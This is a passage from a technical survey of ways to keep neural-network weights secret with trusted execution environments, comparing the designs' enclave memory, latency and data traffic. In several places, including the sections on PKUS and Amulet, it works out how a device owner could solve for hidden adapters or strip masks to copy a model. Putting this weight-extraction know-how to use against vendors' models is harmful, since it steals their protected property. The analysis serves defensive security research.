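$$\beta\cdot\text{attention} + (1-\beta)\cdot\text{linear attention}.$$

A penalty pushes $\beta$ down, and modules where it ends up small switch to the linear version.

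This leaves two gaps. Modules with a large $\beta$ still multiply queries by keys, so they have to run inside the enclave or on unmasked values, and the 0.089 percent doesn't include them. The replacement modules also have new weights, which the vendor trains with the rest of the model and then offloads. Unless the vendor trains them only on public data, weights learned from private data end up on the accelerator, which splitting before training was supposed to prevent.

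### Adapters without masks

In *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, Cai, An and colleagues (2025) use adapters in an enclave for a different purpose. Their system, PKUS, lets companies contribute specialist knowledge to a language-model service without revealing it. Each company trains an adapter on its own data and loads the adapter into an enclave on the service's server. The attacker is the service's operator, who controls the GPU running the public backbone.

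PKUS shows that adapters in an enclave work with text-generating models. On Llama-3.2-1B, pruning removed 61 to 80 percent of the adapter weights. The model then scored 95.8 percent on classifying film reviews and 89.2 percent on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both scores were within 0.1 percentage points of those with unpruned adapters. An average request took 8.3 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds when the model ran entirely on the GPU and 86.2 seconds when it ran entirely in the enclave.

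In PKUS, the GPU sends each adapter its input $x$ and gets back $B(Ax)$, and Cai and colleagues describe no mask on either. They compare PKUS's confidentiality with that of cryptographic methods in general terms and report no attempt to extract an adapter. The two small matrices have no activation function between them, so they amount to one linear layer. Most of the projections in Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 inputs, so the operator could solve for an adapter on one of them from 2,048 sufficiently varied tokens, or 16 prompts of 128 tokens. All the adapters have rank 8, and knowing this would help the operator filter out rounding errors.

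Two of the system's features offer only limited protection against this. Companies can cap the number of requests, but 16 prompts is a very low cap for a useful service. When several companies contribute, the backbone uses only the average of their adapters' outputs, but an operator who saw only that average could still solve for the average adapter, which is enough to copy the combined model.

Adding masks to PKUS would require redesigning it. Its activation functions run on the GPU and need the true values, so the enclave could hide those values only if it also ran the activation functions. In TEESlice, the enclave runs both the secret layers and the activation functions, which is slower but makes masking possible.

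### Shielding only some of the adapters

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AegisGuard* that keeping every adapter in the enclave causes too much traffic between the enclave and the rest of the device, so they shield only the adapters that matter most for model theft and leave the others on the GPU.

AegisGuard chooses which adapters to shield by adding random noise during training and using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to rank the adapters by their effect on model stealing. It then prunes the selected adapters so that the enclave handles fewer weights and intermediate values. Wang and colleagues report surrogate accuracy of around 39 percent, about the same as with full shielding. Compared with earlier partitioning designs, latency fell by a factor of two to three and enclave memory use by a factor of four.

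The adapters on the GPU are fully exposed. The vendor trained them on private data, and unlike disguised weights they need no decoding, so an attacker can copy them straight into a surrogate model. Only the shielded adapters remain unknown. Offloading trained adapters gives up TEESlice's main advantage, that no offloaded weight has been trained on private data. As with TensorShield, the vendor relies on a ranking to predict which weights an attacker does not need.

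The 39 percent is good evidence that the ranking works against the attacks in the experiments. It is weaker evidence that the ranking would work against an attacker with more queries, who could use the exposed adapters as a better starting point than the public model alone. Exposed adapters might also reveal whether particular examples were in the training data, even if they don't help much in copying the model, since the benchmark found that the two attacks depend on different layers.

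The shielded adapters still need masks, which could limit the savings. In a fully masked design, values return to the enclave at every activation function anyway, so moving an adapter to the GPU removes its arithmetic from the enclave but doesn't avoid the transfer between the enclave and the GPU. Avoiding that transfer requires running the nearby activation functions on the GPU too, on unmasked values. If the attacker can then read both the input and output of a shielded adapter, they can solve for its weights, as in PKUS.

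### What splitting before training cannot protect

The method needs a public model that already performs well on a task close to the vendor's. Small slices can adjust what a backbone has learned, but they have little capacity to learn a new field. The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 is a mild example, and a medical or industrial model could lose much more accuracy if no similar public model exists.

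A vendor also can't apply the method to a finished model. In these experiments, protecting an existing VGG16 classifier meant training a new network on a ResNet18 backbone. The new network matched the old one's accuracy but could make different mistakes. The vendor needs the original training data to train the replacement and then has to repeat any testing or certification.

The most serious limit of TEESlice is that the entire backbone is public. *CoreGuard* (2024) objects that shielding only the task-related adapters works mainly for traditional models built for one task. If a company spent millions of dollars pretraining its own language model, most of the value is in the backbone, and putting the backbone on the accelerator in plaintext would expose it. Such a company could use TEESlice only by building on someone else's public model, and the slices would then protect only its fine-tuning.

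## What grouped shielding costs in enclave memory and speed

To protect a secret backbone with two-layer blocks, a vendor must put full-size linear layers in the enclave. One feed-forward block of the language model Llama-2-7B has over 200 times as many weights as a set of rank-8 adapters for the same layer.

### Four costs

The enclave has to store the weights of every linear layer it runs and do the arithmetic for those layers, usually more slowly than the accelerator would. At each boundary, the system has to copy values between protected and ordinary memory. If the enclave masks those values, it also needs correction terms, which take a lot of computation to prepare. Moving a linear layer into the enclave adds weights and arithmetic there, but it can remove transfers and correction terms.

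A simple formula gives the effect of the arithmetic. If a share $p$ of it runs in an enclave that is $k$ times slower than the accelerator, the computing time relative to the accelerator alone is

$$1 + p(k-1).$$

This leaves out copying and correction terms.

### One layer of Llama-2-7B

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a gated feed-forward block. The feed-forward block has three matrices of 4,096 by 11,008, or 135 million weights, which occupy 271 MB at 16 bits per weight or 68 MB at 4 bits. Attention has four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, which add 67 million weights, or 134 MB at 16 bits. Each weight is used in one multiplication per token, so the feed-forward block does two thirds of the layer's linear arithmetic.

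An activation-only design holds almost none of these weights, but each token has to make four round trips per layer:

1. The enclave normalises the token's 4,096 values, masks them and sends them out. The accelerator returns a query, a key and a value vector, 12,288 numbers in all.
2. The enclave computes attention itself, because masking doesn't make it any cheaper to multiply queries by keys. It sends out 4,096 numbers for the last attention matrix and gets 4,096 back.
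3. The enclave normalises again and sends out 4,096 numbers. The accelerator returns both branches of the feed-forward block, 22,016 numbers.
4. The enclave applies SiLU, multiplies the branches together and sends out 11,008 numbers. The accelerator returns 4,096.

Each token requires moving 65,792 masked numbers per layer. At four bytes each, a 300-token prompt moves 79 MB per layer, or 2.5 GB over all 32 layers.

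If the enclave instead runs the whole feed-forward block and the accelerator runs attention, 4,096 numbers enter the enclave and 4,096 leave it for each token. Attention on the accelerator needs the true values, so the numbers are unmasked and take two bytes each. The same prompt then moves 4.9 MB per layer, about a sixteenth as much.

These are the costs of several groupings for one layer and 300 tokens, with weights at 16 bits:

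| Inside the enclave | Weights held | Multiplications | Copied across boundaries | Correction terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, normalisation, attention scores | 16 KB | 0.7 billion | 79 MB | 51 MB |
| The above and rank-8 adapters | 1.3 MB | 0.9 billion | 79 MB | 51 MB |
| Activations, normalisation, attention scores, feed-forward block | 271 MB | 41 billion | 29 MB | 20 MB |
| Feed-forward block only | 271 MB | 41 billion | 5 MB | None |
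| Whole layer | 405 MB | 61 billion | 5 MB | None |

Except in the last row, some of the layer's weights remain on the accelerator. The vendor has to disguise those weights, accept that the owner can copy them, or, with adapters, build on weights that are already public. Adapters need only about 40 MB of memory for the whole model, but they do not reduce traffic. AegisGuard gets its savings by shielding only some of the adapters.

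An activation-only design also needs more memory than the 16 KB in the first row. An enclave that computes attention must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, or encrypt them and store them outside. For Llama-2-7B at 16 bits, the keys and values take about half a megabyte per token, or 157 MB for 300 tokens.

### Prompts and generated tokens

In Wu and colleagues' timings of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the secure-world processor was 15.5 times slower than the NPU on a 128-token prompt. With $k = 15.5$, shielding one of Llama-2-7B's 32 feed-forward blocks would increase computing time by 30 percent. Shielding all 32 would put 66 percent of the linear arithmetic inside the enclave and take 10.5 times as long as the NPU alone. That is only about 1.5 times faster than running everything in the enclave, so a vendor who cares about prompt speed can shield only a few such blocks.

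The slowdown can be much smaller when the model is generating its answer. It then processes one token at a time and has to read every weight for each token, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. On a development board with a Rockchip processor, Wang and colleagues found that the NPU processed prompts 12.5 times faster than the CPU but generated tokens only 1.3 times faster. At that ratio ($k = 1.3$), shielding all 32 feed-forward blocks would slow generation by about 20 percent.

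A separate graphics card has its own fast memory, so the speed gap between it and the CPU remains large. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng et al., 2026) gives a memory speed of 4 TB per second for NVIDIA's H20 server GPU and up to 500 GB per second for modern server CPUs. Grouping layers in the enclave therefore suits a phone or board, where the CPU and NPU share memory, better than a PC with a graphics card. However, phones have much less enclave memory to spare.

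### When a block does not fit

Intel SGX keeps enclave data in a protected region of main memory called the enclave page cache. If an enclave is larger than this region, the operating system's SGX driver has to swap 4 KB pages in and out. *CCX* (2026), a paper on running SGX programs on Arm chips, lists the processor instructions for swapping. They block a page from further use, track whether any processor core still refers to it, encrypt it and save it elsewhere. Another instruction brings the page back when the enclave next needs it.

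Paging works badly for neural networks because they read their weights in the same order on every pass. Suppose an enclave with 90 MB available runs the 271 MB feed-forward block. If the driver removes the least recently used page each time, it removes each page shortly before the next pass needs it. Every pass then reloads all 66,048 pages. A whole prompt needs only one pass, but each generated token needs another, so generating 50 tokens would reload 13.5 GB for this one block.

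At 4 bits each, the weights take 68 MB and fit in enclave memory. But for a 300-token prompt, the outputs of the two branches take another 26 MB at four bytes per number, for a total of 94 MB. The enclave could avoid paging by processing the prompt in smaller pieces.

Shanker, Kumar and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect with intermediate values in *MazeNet*. Their system divides an image classifier between untrusted machines and enclaves with 128 MB of protected memory each. For batches of up to eight images, throughput on the classifier VGG16 was within 20 percent of throughput with the same layers outside the enclaves. With larger batches, the intermediate values overflowed this memory and throughput fell. The 20 percent figure probably understates how much the enclaves slow down computation, because at small batch sizes the system spent most of its time waiting for the untrusted machines.

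### How much memory real enclaves have

The first version of SGX reserved 128 MB of memory for enclaves, of which programs could use about 90 MB, according to *Leaking Queries On Secure Stream Processing Systems* (2025). Intel lists a maximum of 256 MB for server processors before the third Xeon Scalable generation, and 512 GB per processor from that generation on. An older version of the same Intel page lists 512 GB for some fourth-generation models and 128 GB for others.

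| Enclave | Protected memory | What fits from Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller with TrustZone | 64 KB | Less than a thousandth of a feed-forward block at 4 bits |
| TrustZone on the ShadowNet board | 14 MB | Rank-8 adapters for about ten layers |
| First SGX | About 90 MB usable | One feed-forward block at 4 bits |
| Xeon before the third Scalable generation | Up to 256 MB | Two whole layers at 4 bits |
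| Phone with 2 GB set aside | 2 GB | Nearly all the feed-forward blocks at 4 bits |
| Third-generation Xeon Scalable | Up to 512 GB per processor | The whole model at 16 bits |

Intel increased protected memory on servers by removing a safeguard, the tree of counters that early SGX used to detect anyone who altered protected memory or put old contents back. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), Intel engineers explain that adding a level to the tree would have protected eight times as much memory, but the processor would have had to make more memory accesses.

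According to its engineers, the new design still stops software attacks but no longer detects physical tampering with memory. The encryption also protects secrets from a physical attacker who sees the encrypted data once, but not from one who watches it change. A device owner has the physical access that these attacks require. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey of databases that run in enclaves, describes the same trade-off. SGX on personal computers kept the counter tree and never exceeded 128 MB, and Intel has since dropped SGX from its desktop processors. A vendor who wants a large SGX enclave therefore has to run the model on a server.

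Memory is no longer the main problem on a recent Xeon server with a large protected region. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran all of Llama-2-7B inside SGX on such a server, using the largest protected region available to avoid paging. Throughput was only 4.8 to 6.15 percent lower than on the same processor without SGX. They measured a similar loss of 4 to 8 percent on a GPU with its own enclave. Because the Xeon is still slower than a GPU, most of the slowdown from shielding a layer on such a server comes from running it on the processor instead of the GPU.

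### Memory on phones and microcontrollers

On phones, memory set aside for an enclave is unavailable to apps and the operating system. *Tessera* (2026) gives the example of an 8 GB phone that sets aside 2 GB, leaving 6 GB for everything else. All 32 feed-forward blocks of Llama-2-7B would take 2.2 GB with 4-bit weights.

The phone could reserve memory just while the model runs, but TrustZone needs large contiguous blocks. Wu and colleagues found that assembling a contiguous 8 GB on a board with 16 GB took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation. Permanently reserving the 8 GB cut a database's throughput on the same board from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Releasing it after each answer made the next answer's first token take 2.54 times as long.

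Loading the weights takes time too. Wang and colleagues report a full start-up delay of 11.6 seconds for an 8-bit Llama-3-8B. Assembling the memory accounts for up to 4.2 seconds of this and decrypting the weights for 0.9 seconds. These delays should be much shorter for a single 4-bit feed-forward block, which is less than a hundredth of that model's size.

Microcontrollers have too little secure memory to shield much of a model. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a board with 64 KB of secure memory, which could not hold its 76 KB image classifier. The last three layers took 38.6 KB, but the secure world would also need the software that runs them. VECODI leaves that software in the normal world and has the secure world fence off part of the ordinary memory while the model runs. This added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference that took 1.16 seconds.

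The isolated area has more room because the board has 192 KB of ordinary memory, but Kiri and colleagues still protected only the last three layers. That placement usually failed to prevent model stealing in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### When copying cancels the gain

Shanker and colleagues argue that offloading only linear layers is inefficient because nonlinear layers so often follow them. They give these figures for how much data each image then moves between the enclave and the GPU:

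| Network | Enclave to GPU | GPU to enclave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 34.77 MB | 51.71 MB | 86.48 MB |
| ResNet50 | 38.70 MB | 40.39 MB | 79.09 MB |
| DenseNet201 | 91.43 MB | 29.96 MB | 121.39 MB |

MazeNet cuts the traffic by running longer stretches of the network, including the activation functions, on untrusted machines, with shorter stretches in enclaves between them. Running VGG16 this way transfers about 10 MB per image. To hide the offloaded weights, MazeNet mixes them with fake neurons and layers, and the enclave throws away the fake outputs.

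With MazeNet, VGG16 responded in 0.6 seconds, compared with 3 seconds when it ran entirely inside an enclave. ResNet50 and DenseNet201 were no faster, because transferring data and using digital signatures to discourage tampering took as much time as MazeNet saved. The fake layers also increased the arithmetic for the three networks by a factor of five to eight.

The protection is also doubtful. Shanker and colleagues calculate an attacker's chance of guessing which outputs are real, but an attacker with the public ancestor could instead compare each neuron with the ancestor's, as ArrowMatch does, and keep the ones that match. Shanker and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the original architecture, and they don't report testing this attack.

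Language models make the traffic problem worse if the accelerator also multiplies queries by keys. The enclave must then receive a score for every pair of tokens in every attention head, apply softmax and send the results back. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, so a 300-token prompt produces 2.9 million scores per layer. A 6,000-token prompt produces 1.15 billion, which take up 2.3 GB at 16 bits each, and the enclave sends back the same amount of data after softmax.

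Chen and colleagues measured this kind of split on a server with an H20 GPU. They used it to verify the GPU's answers rather than to hide weights, but the transfers are similar. With 6,000-token prompts, attention took longer with the split than entirely inside the enclave on all four models they tested, though the linear layers outside attention still ran faster with the GPU. When the models generated 10,000 tokens, the whole model ran slower with the split than in the enclave alone. This slowdown is somewhat exaggerated because the GPU was given room for the keys and values of only 2,000 tokens, which forced extra copying.

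Computing attention inside the enclave avoids these transfers, leaving only the 2.5 GB calculated earlier to move for a 300-token prompt. On the server that Chen and colleagues used, data moved at up to 32 GB per second between protected and shared memory and at about 15 GB per second between shared memory and the GPU. At those speeds, copying 2.5 GB through both stages would take about a quarter of a second.

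### SecureInfer

Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *SecureInfer*, propose a split for language models that seems, from its description, to group activation functions with the linear layers around them. They tested a shortened LLaMA-2 with four layers on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. The input was 300 tokens long, the model generated 50 tokens, and the results are averages over ten runs:

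| Where the model ran | Time to first token | Time between later tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU alone | 57 ms | 57 ms | 17.40 |
| SecureInfer | 123 ms | 118 ms | 8.44 |
| CPU alone, no enclave | 469 ms | 447 ms | 2.23 |
| Enclave alone | 564 ms | 553 ms | 1.81 |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times as fast as the enclave alone and about half as fast as the GPU, but it is unclear which layers ran where. According to the abstract, the nonlinear layers run inside the enclave, along with the attention projections, the feed-forward transformations and any adapters. In the paper's placement table, those linear layers are also inside the enclave, but SiLU and ReLU are on the GPU, together with the additions and multiplications between layers. The text is consistent with the table and describes activation functions as "performance-sensitive yet predictable".

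If the abstract is right, each gated feed-forward block could run entirely in the enclave, and the owner would see only its input and output. An attacker would then need the harder methods for two-layer blocks.

If the table is right, the enclave sends out the results of two linear layers, the GPU applies SiLU and multiplies the branches, and the enclave takes the product back for the third linear layer. SecureInfer masks values in transit, but the masks would have to be removed before the GPU applied SiLU, so the owner could read the input and output of all three linear layers. With LLaMA-2's usual dimensions, solving for the weights of the first two would take 4,096 sufficiently varied tokens, or 14 prompts of 300 tokens each. The third would take 37 such prompts because it has 11,008 inputs. The enclave would have to hold the entire 271 MB block but would protect it no better than three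 separate linear layers.

The speeds don't fit either description. An enclave runs on the CPU, so it can't do the same arithmetic faster than the CPU does alone. With the usual dimensions, the linear layers that SecureInfer supposedly keeps in the enclave hold almost four fifths of the weights used for each token in the four-layer model. A token took 447 milliseconds on the CPU alone, so those layers should have taken more than 300 milliseconds in the enclave, but SecureInfer took only 118 milliseconds for the whole token. The prototype therefore probably ran most of the large matrix multiplications on the GPU, and its 8.44 tokens per second is poor evidence of how much grouping slows inference.

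There are other reasons not to extrapolate from these timings. The first token took hardly longer than the later ones, even though it required processing the whole input, possibly because the prototype reprocessed all the tokens at every step or because fixed delays took up most of the time. The listed processor, a Core i9-14900KF, belongs to a generation of desktop chips without SGX, so the enclave timings may come from a software simulation.

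In measurements of individual transfers, copying one tensor (a block of numbers) from the GPU to the CPU took 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds, while sending one from the enclave to the GPU took less than 0.01. An activation-only design for the full Llama-2-7B would fetch seven tensors from the GPU per layer, or 224 for each generated token. If small tensors take as long to copy as those measured, that adds 45 to 67 milliseconds per token. Shielding the feed-forward blocks and running attention on the GPU would require only 32 fetches per token, which would take 6 to 10 milliseconds.

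The security test can't show which placement is safer, because the attacker saw only the model's final outputs. Nayan and colleagues trained a smaller model on those outputs. On a set of questions about everyday physical situations, the copy of LLaMA-2 matched 82.6 percent of the original's tokens without a defence and 56.4 percent with one.

But the defence also added random changes to the outputs, and these probably account for the whole improvement. Nayan and colleagues compared outputs and confirmed that they stay almost the same when layers move between the enclave and the GPU, so moving layers can't hinder an attacker who sees only the outputs. They didn't test an attacker who reads the values passing between the enclave and the GPU.

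### Consecutive layers in TrustZone

*TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) avoids internal boundaries by shrinking an image classifier until all of it can run in TrustZone. The host program passes the image in through shared memory. When several layers run in sequence, their intermediate results stay in secure memory, and only the last block's output goes back to the host. The enclave frees each intermediate result as soon as it has used it, which keeps peak memory low.

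To reduce the arithmetic, TEE-X replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two narrower ones and stores them at 4 bits per weight. Layers that are more sensitive to random changes get wider matrices. It also uses the processor's vector instructions, which handle four numbers at a time. Wilson and colleagues tested it on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier board with DeiT-Small, an image classifier of about 83 MB, and the CIFAR-10 images:

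| Version | Accuracy | Time per image | Peak enclave memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original in TrustZone, simple code | 97.29% | 4.43 s | Not reported |
| Original in TrustZone, vector instructions | 97.29% | 1.80 s | Not reported |
| TEE-X, half the arithmetic | 96.48% | 1.08 s | 21.9 MB |
| TEE-X, a fifth of the arithmetic | 94.64% | 0.96 s | 10.1 MB |
| Original on the GPU | 97.29% | 1.02 s | None |

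Vector instructions alone made the enclave about 2.5 times as fast without changing the model. Some of an enclave's slowness may therefore come from unoptimised code, and comparisons that use such code make offloading look better than it is.

Wilson and colleagues also timed two kinds of partitioned design with the same vector instructions. Running the full model in TrustZone, without offloading, took 1.79 seconds. One partitioned design cut that by about a fifth, to 1.46 seconds, but the other took 3.13 seconds.

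TEE-X's speed relative to the GPU is less impressive than it looks, because the GPU baseline was probably inefficient. DeiT-Small needs only a few billion multiplications for a standard-sized image, which this GPU should finish in well under a second. The compression also lowered accuracy more on ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 classes, from 79.72 to 76.44 percent.

The prototype also does not fully hide the weights. The host program loads them into ordinary memory before sharing them with the enclave, so a vendor would have to encrypt them first and decrypt them in secure memory. That is manageable for a compressed model of 3.5 MB, but a single layer of Llama-2-7B has about ten times as many weights as even the original DeiT-Small.

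## Designs that remove the boundaries inside the network

If a shielded block covers the whole network, the device's owner sees only the network's input and output. Running such a block on the enclave's own processor is too slow for most models. One alternative is to disguise the entire network, including its activation functions, and run it on the untrusted accelerator. Another is to make the accelerator part of the enclave.

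### Amulet's two-sided masks

Amulet, the system by Mao and colleagues, disguises the whole network. Before inference, the enclave draws secret invertible matrices $P$, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ and masks both the input $X$ and the weights $W$ of a linear layer:

$$\widetilde X = PXQ_0,\qquad \widetilde W = Q_0^{-1}WQ_1,\qquad \widetilde X\widetilde W = P(XW)Q_1.$$

$Q_0$ cancels in the multiplication, so the GPU gets the layer's true output multiplied by $P$ on the left and $Q_1$ on the right. The masked weights of the next linear layer start with $Q_1^{-1}$, so the GPU can continue without returning to the enclave. Because the $Q$ matrices mix all the columns together, an attacker can't simply match the masked columns to the public ancestor's columns, as in the attacks on earlier masking schemes.

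Take a single token with the values $(1, 2)$ and these weights and masks:

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\1&-2\end{bmatrix},\qquad P=2,\qquad Q_0=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

With only one token, $P$ is a single number. The layer's true output is $(3, -2)$. The GPU receives the masked input $(6, 4)$ and the masked weights

$$\widetilde W=\begin{bmatrix}1&3\\0&-4\end{bmatrix},$$

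and multiplies them to get $(6, 2)$. Dividing by 2 and multiplying by $Q_1^{-1}$ would turn this back into $(3, -2)$.

### Absorb, shuffle and squeeze

The GPU can't apply a ReLU to $(6, 2)$. Both numbers are positive, so nothing would change, but the correct result is $(3, 0)$. Amulet therefore replaces the masks with a shuffle before the activation and restores them afterwards. The enclave prepares two matrices for this. $M_1$ removes $P$, so here it is ½. $M_2$ removes $Q_1$, multiplies the values by secret positive numbers and shuffles them:

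$$M_2=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1&-1&1\\-1&1&-2&2\\1&0&1&0\\1&0&2&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The GPU then works through three steps:

1. Absorb: it expands the masked values into a longer list. Here it makes two copies of each, so $(6, 2)$ becomes $(6, 6, 2, 2)$. The real system multiplies each value by a matrix of random numbers.
2. Shuffle: it multiplies by $M_1$ and $M_2$ and gets $(-4, 6, -6, 9)$. These are the true values, 3 and −2, each multiplied by 2 and by 3 and then shuffled. ReLU now gives $(0, 6, 0, 9)$.
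3. Squeeze: it reverses the two matrices to get $(6, 6, 6, 6)$ and merges the copies into $(6, 6)$. This is the correct result, $(3, 0)$, with $P$ and $Q_1$ back in place.

Positive multipliers pass through ReLU unchanged but not through GELU, so Amulet handles GELU by setting one of the secret multipliers to 1 and keeping only the results from that multiplier. In attention, the enclave shuffles the tokens instead, because softmax on shuffled tokens gives the same results in the shuffled order.

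The owner knows the network's input, so the enclave also subtracts a fresh random matrix from it before masking and gives the GPU a correction to add after the first layer. The GPU sends the masked output to the enclave, which removes the masks and releases only the predicted label. Inference needs two exchanges with the enclave, however deep the network is.

### Speed and preparation

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with an early version of Intel SGX and an RTX 2070 Super graphics card. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the unprotected GPU, with no change in accuracy. The image classifiers ran 8 to 9 times faster than they did entirely inside the enclave, but the language models were too large for the enclave to make this comparison. Amulet was also about two to three times faster than TEESlice and TSQP, mainly because it transfers so little data.

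The masks take up storage outside the enclave. ResNet-18 grew from 43 to 56 MB, and the much deeper ResNet-152 from 223 to 677 MB, because every activation function adds several large matrices.

The latency figures also exclude preparation time. Initially masking GPT-2-small took 4.5 seconds, and generating fresh masks took 0.72 seconds for each later inference. The enclave can do this while the device is idle. But the test task was classifying film reviews, which takes one pass through the network. Generating text takes one pass per token, so if each pass needed new masks that took 0.72 seconds to generate, a 100-token answer would require 72 seconds of preparation.

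### What Amulet's proof misses

Mao and colleagues prove that the masked weights and values have zero mutual information with the originals, so an attacker learns nothing from them. The proof assumes that the enclave leaks nothing and that the masks are secret, independent and drawn uniformly from all invertible matrices. No such uniform distribution exists for matrices of ordinary decimal numbers, and Amulet draws its mask entries from between −1 and 1. Doubling every weight therefore doubles the typical size of the masked weights, so an attacker learns at least something about the scale of the originals.

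The activation step reveals more. In the example, the GPU holds $(-4, 6, -6, 9)$, which shows that the layer had both a positive and a negative output. With GELU, one of the multipliers is 1, so the GPU holds every true value, though shuffled and mixed with other numbers. The GPU multiplies $M_1$, $M_2$ and the masked input together, and the product reveals the true values. The proof's conclusion that none of the three reveals them is based on examining each one separately.

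The published formulas also appear to reveal the masks on the weights. The owner can read $M_2$ because the GPU uses it. Its first column is $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$. The top and bottom halves are −1 and 1 times $(1, 1)$, so this column must come from the column $(-1, 1)$ of $Q_1^{-1}$. The second column, $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, similarly gives $(1, 0)$. These are the two columns of $Q_1^{-1}$, with their order swapped.

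The same method works on larger matrices, because every column of $M_2$ is built from one column of $Q_1^{-1}$ and one column of a smaller random matrix. An attacker who does this for the activations before and after a linear layer can remove both masks from the layer's weights. This leaves the vendor's own matrix with its neurons reordered and possibly multiplied by a single constant. Reordering neurons consistently throughout the network doesn't change its answers, so the attacker would have a working copy without needing a public ancestor or many queries.

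Mao and colleagues don't discuss this attack. They compare the statistics of the masked and original weights, which look very different, but report no attempt to recover the weights from the activation matrices. Unless an implementation hides those matrices in some way the paper doesn't describe, Amulet's speed is not evidence that a vendor can safely run everything outside the enclave.

*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes a related weakness in KV-Cloak, which disguises a language model's stored keys and values with secret matrices and a shuffle. When an input repeats the same token, many different shuffles have the same effect, so an attacker has fewer possibilities to try than the size of the shuffle suggests. The remaining differences can expose the secret matrices, which KV-Cloak reuses. Amulet changes its shuffles for every inference but also reuses its $Q$ matrices. The tests cover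 only KV-Cloak, so they don't show whether this attack would work on Amulet.

### Lending the NPU to TrustZone

The alternative is to leave the weights undisguised and extend the enclave to cover the accelerator. TZ-LLM, by Wang and colleagues, does this on a board with a Rockchip RK3588, a phone-class chip with an NPU. The usual NPU driver has about 60,000 lines of code and depends on much of the operating system, so moving it into the secure world would greatly increase the code the vendor has to trust. TZ-LLM instead leaves the driver in the normal world, where it still handles scheduling and power, and adds a driver of about 1,000 lines to the secure world.

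When the model needs the NPU, the normal driver queues an empty placeholder job. Once the placeholder's turn comes, the secure driver takes over. It blocks the normal world from controlling the NPU, waits for any earlier job to finish and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. After running the real job, it hands the NPU back. The secure driver also numbers its jobs, so a malicious operating system can't repeat them or run them out of order.

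The weights of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B take up 7.9 GB, about half of the board's memory, so TZ-LLM claims memory in stages, just before the model needs it. While the NPU works on one layer, the system loads and decrypts the weights for later ones. Afterwards it releases memory in reverse order, which keeps the protected region contiguous. It leaves the first layers' weights in place if no other program needs the space.

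Wang and colleagues compared TZ-LLM with a simple version that loads the whole model into TrustZone and runs it on the CPU. For Llama-3-8B, the simple version spent about 165 seconds processing a 512-token prompt before producing the first token. Across four models and three prompt lengths, TZ-LLM cut the time to the first token by 77 to 91 percent.

The fairest baseline is an unprotected system that also loads its weights from storage each time. Compared with this baseline on three sets of realistic tasks, TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer on average to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly. An unprotected model already in memory started much faster, particularly on short prompts. With 512-token prompts, the difference was only 13.0 to 18.9 percent, because TZ-LLM does most of the loading while the NPU is busy.

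No values inside the network are readable, so the owner cannot set up equations to solve for the weights. The operating system still has access to the size of each weight matrix and the duration of each NPU job, which may reveal the architecture but not the weights. Physical attacks remain possible.

### Lending the NPU to a protected virtual machine

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids TrustZone's small memory and specialised operating system by running the model in a protected virtual machine. The virtual machine has its own copy of Linux, so it can use the manufacturer's NPU driver unchanged. A hypervisor, a small program more privileged than the phone's operating system, keeps other software out of the virtual machine's memory. It also controls which memory the NPU can reach and resets the NPU before another program uses it.

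ASGARD adds a little over 2,000 lines of code to the hypervisor's existing 12,000. The virtual machine adds much more trusted code, though Moon and colleagues shrank its image to 17.4 MB by removing everything the model didn't need. They gave the virtual machine 512 MB of memory, which is enough for the small image and text models they tested but far too little for Llama-3-8B.

On the image classifier MobileNetV1, ASGARD added 2.01 percent to the unprotected latency and was 4.3 times faster than a simulated version of ShadowNet. When Moon and colleagues removed ShadowNet's disguises, ASGARD was still 1.43 times faster. This suggests that the disguises cause most of ShadowNet's delay, but that splitting the network adds substantial delay even without them.

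ASGARD has its own boundaries, wherever the network uses an operation that the NPU doesn't support. The CPU then has to take over, which briefly returns control to the phone's operating system. No plaintext leaves the virtual machine, but each interruption takes time. Moon and colleagues group the unsupported operations together where the network's structure allows it. In the decoder of a small language model, this reduced the interruptions from 38 to 20 and the added latency from 33.9 to 3.3 percent.

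The operating system still delivers the NPU's interrupts, so an attacker could signal that a job has finished before it has, making the model continue with incomplete values. Moon and colleagues say this could in principle let weights pass through to later layers, but they think extracting a whole model this way would be difficult. They don't defend against physical attacks. The protected virtual machine won't start if the owner has unlocked the device to install other system software.

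Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture is meant to protect whole virtual machines in hardware. Moon and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no hardware supporting it was available. Slides from Samsung Research (2026) list much slower model loading and a restriction to small, quantised models among the obstacles to running AI models this way.

### Confidential GPUs in data centres

Recent NVIDIA server GPUs can join an enclave. The CPU runs the model's software in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's owner can't read, and encrypts everything it sends to the GPU. Before sending the weights, the vendor can check signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU. The GPU runs the model at nearly its normal speed, so most of the overhead comes from communication.

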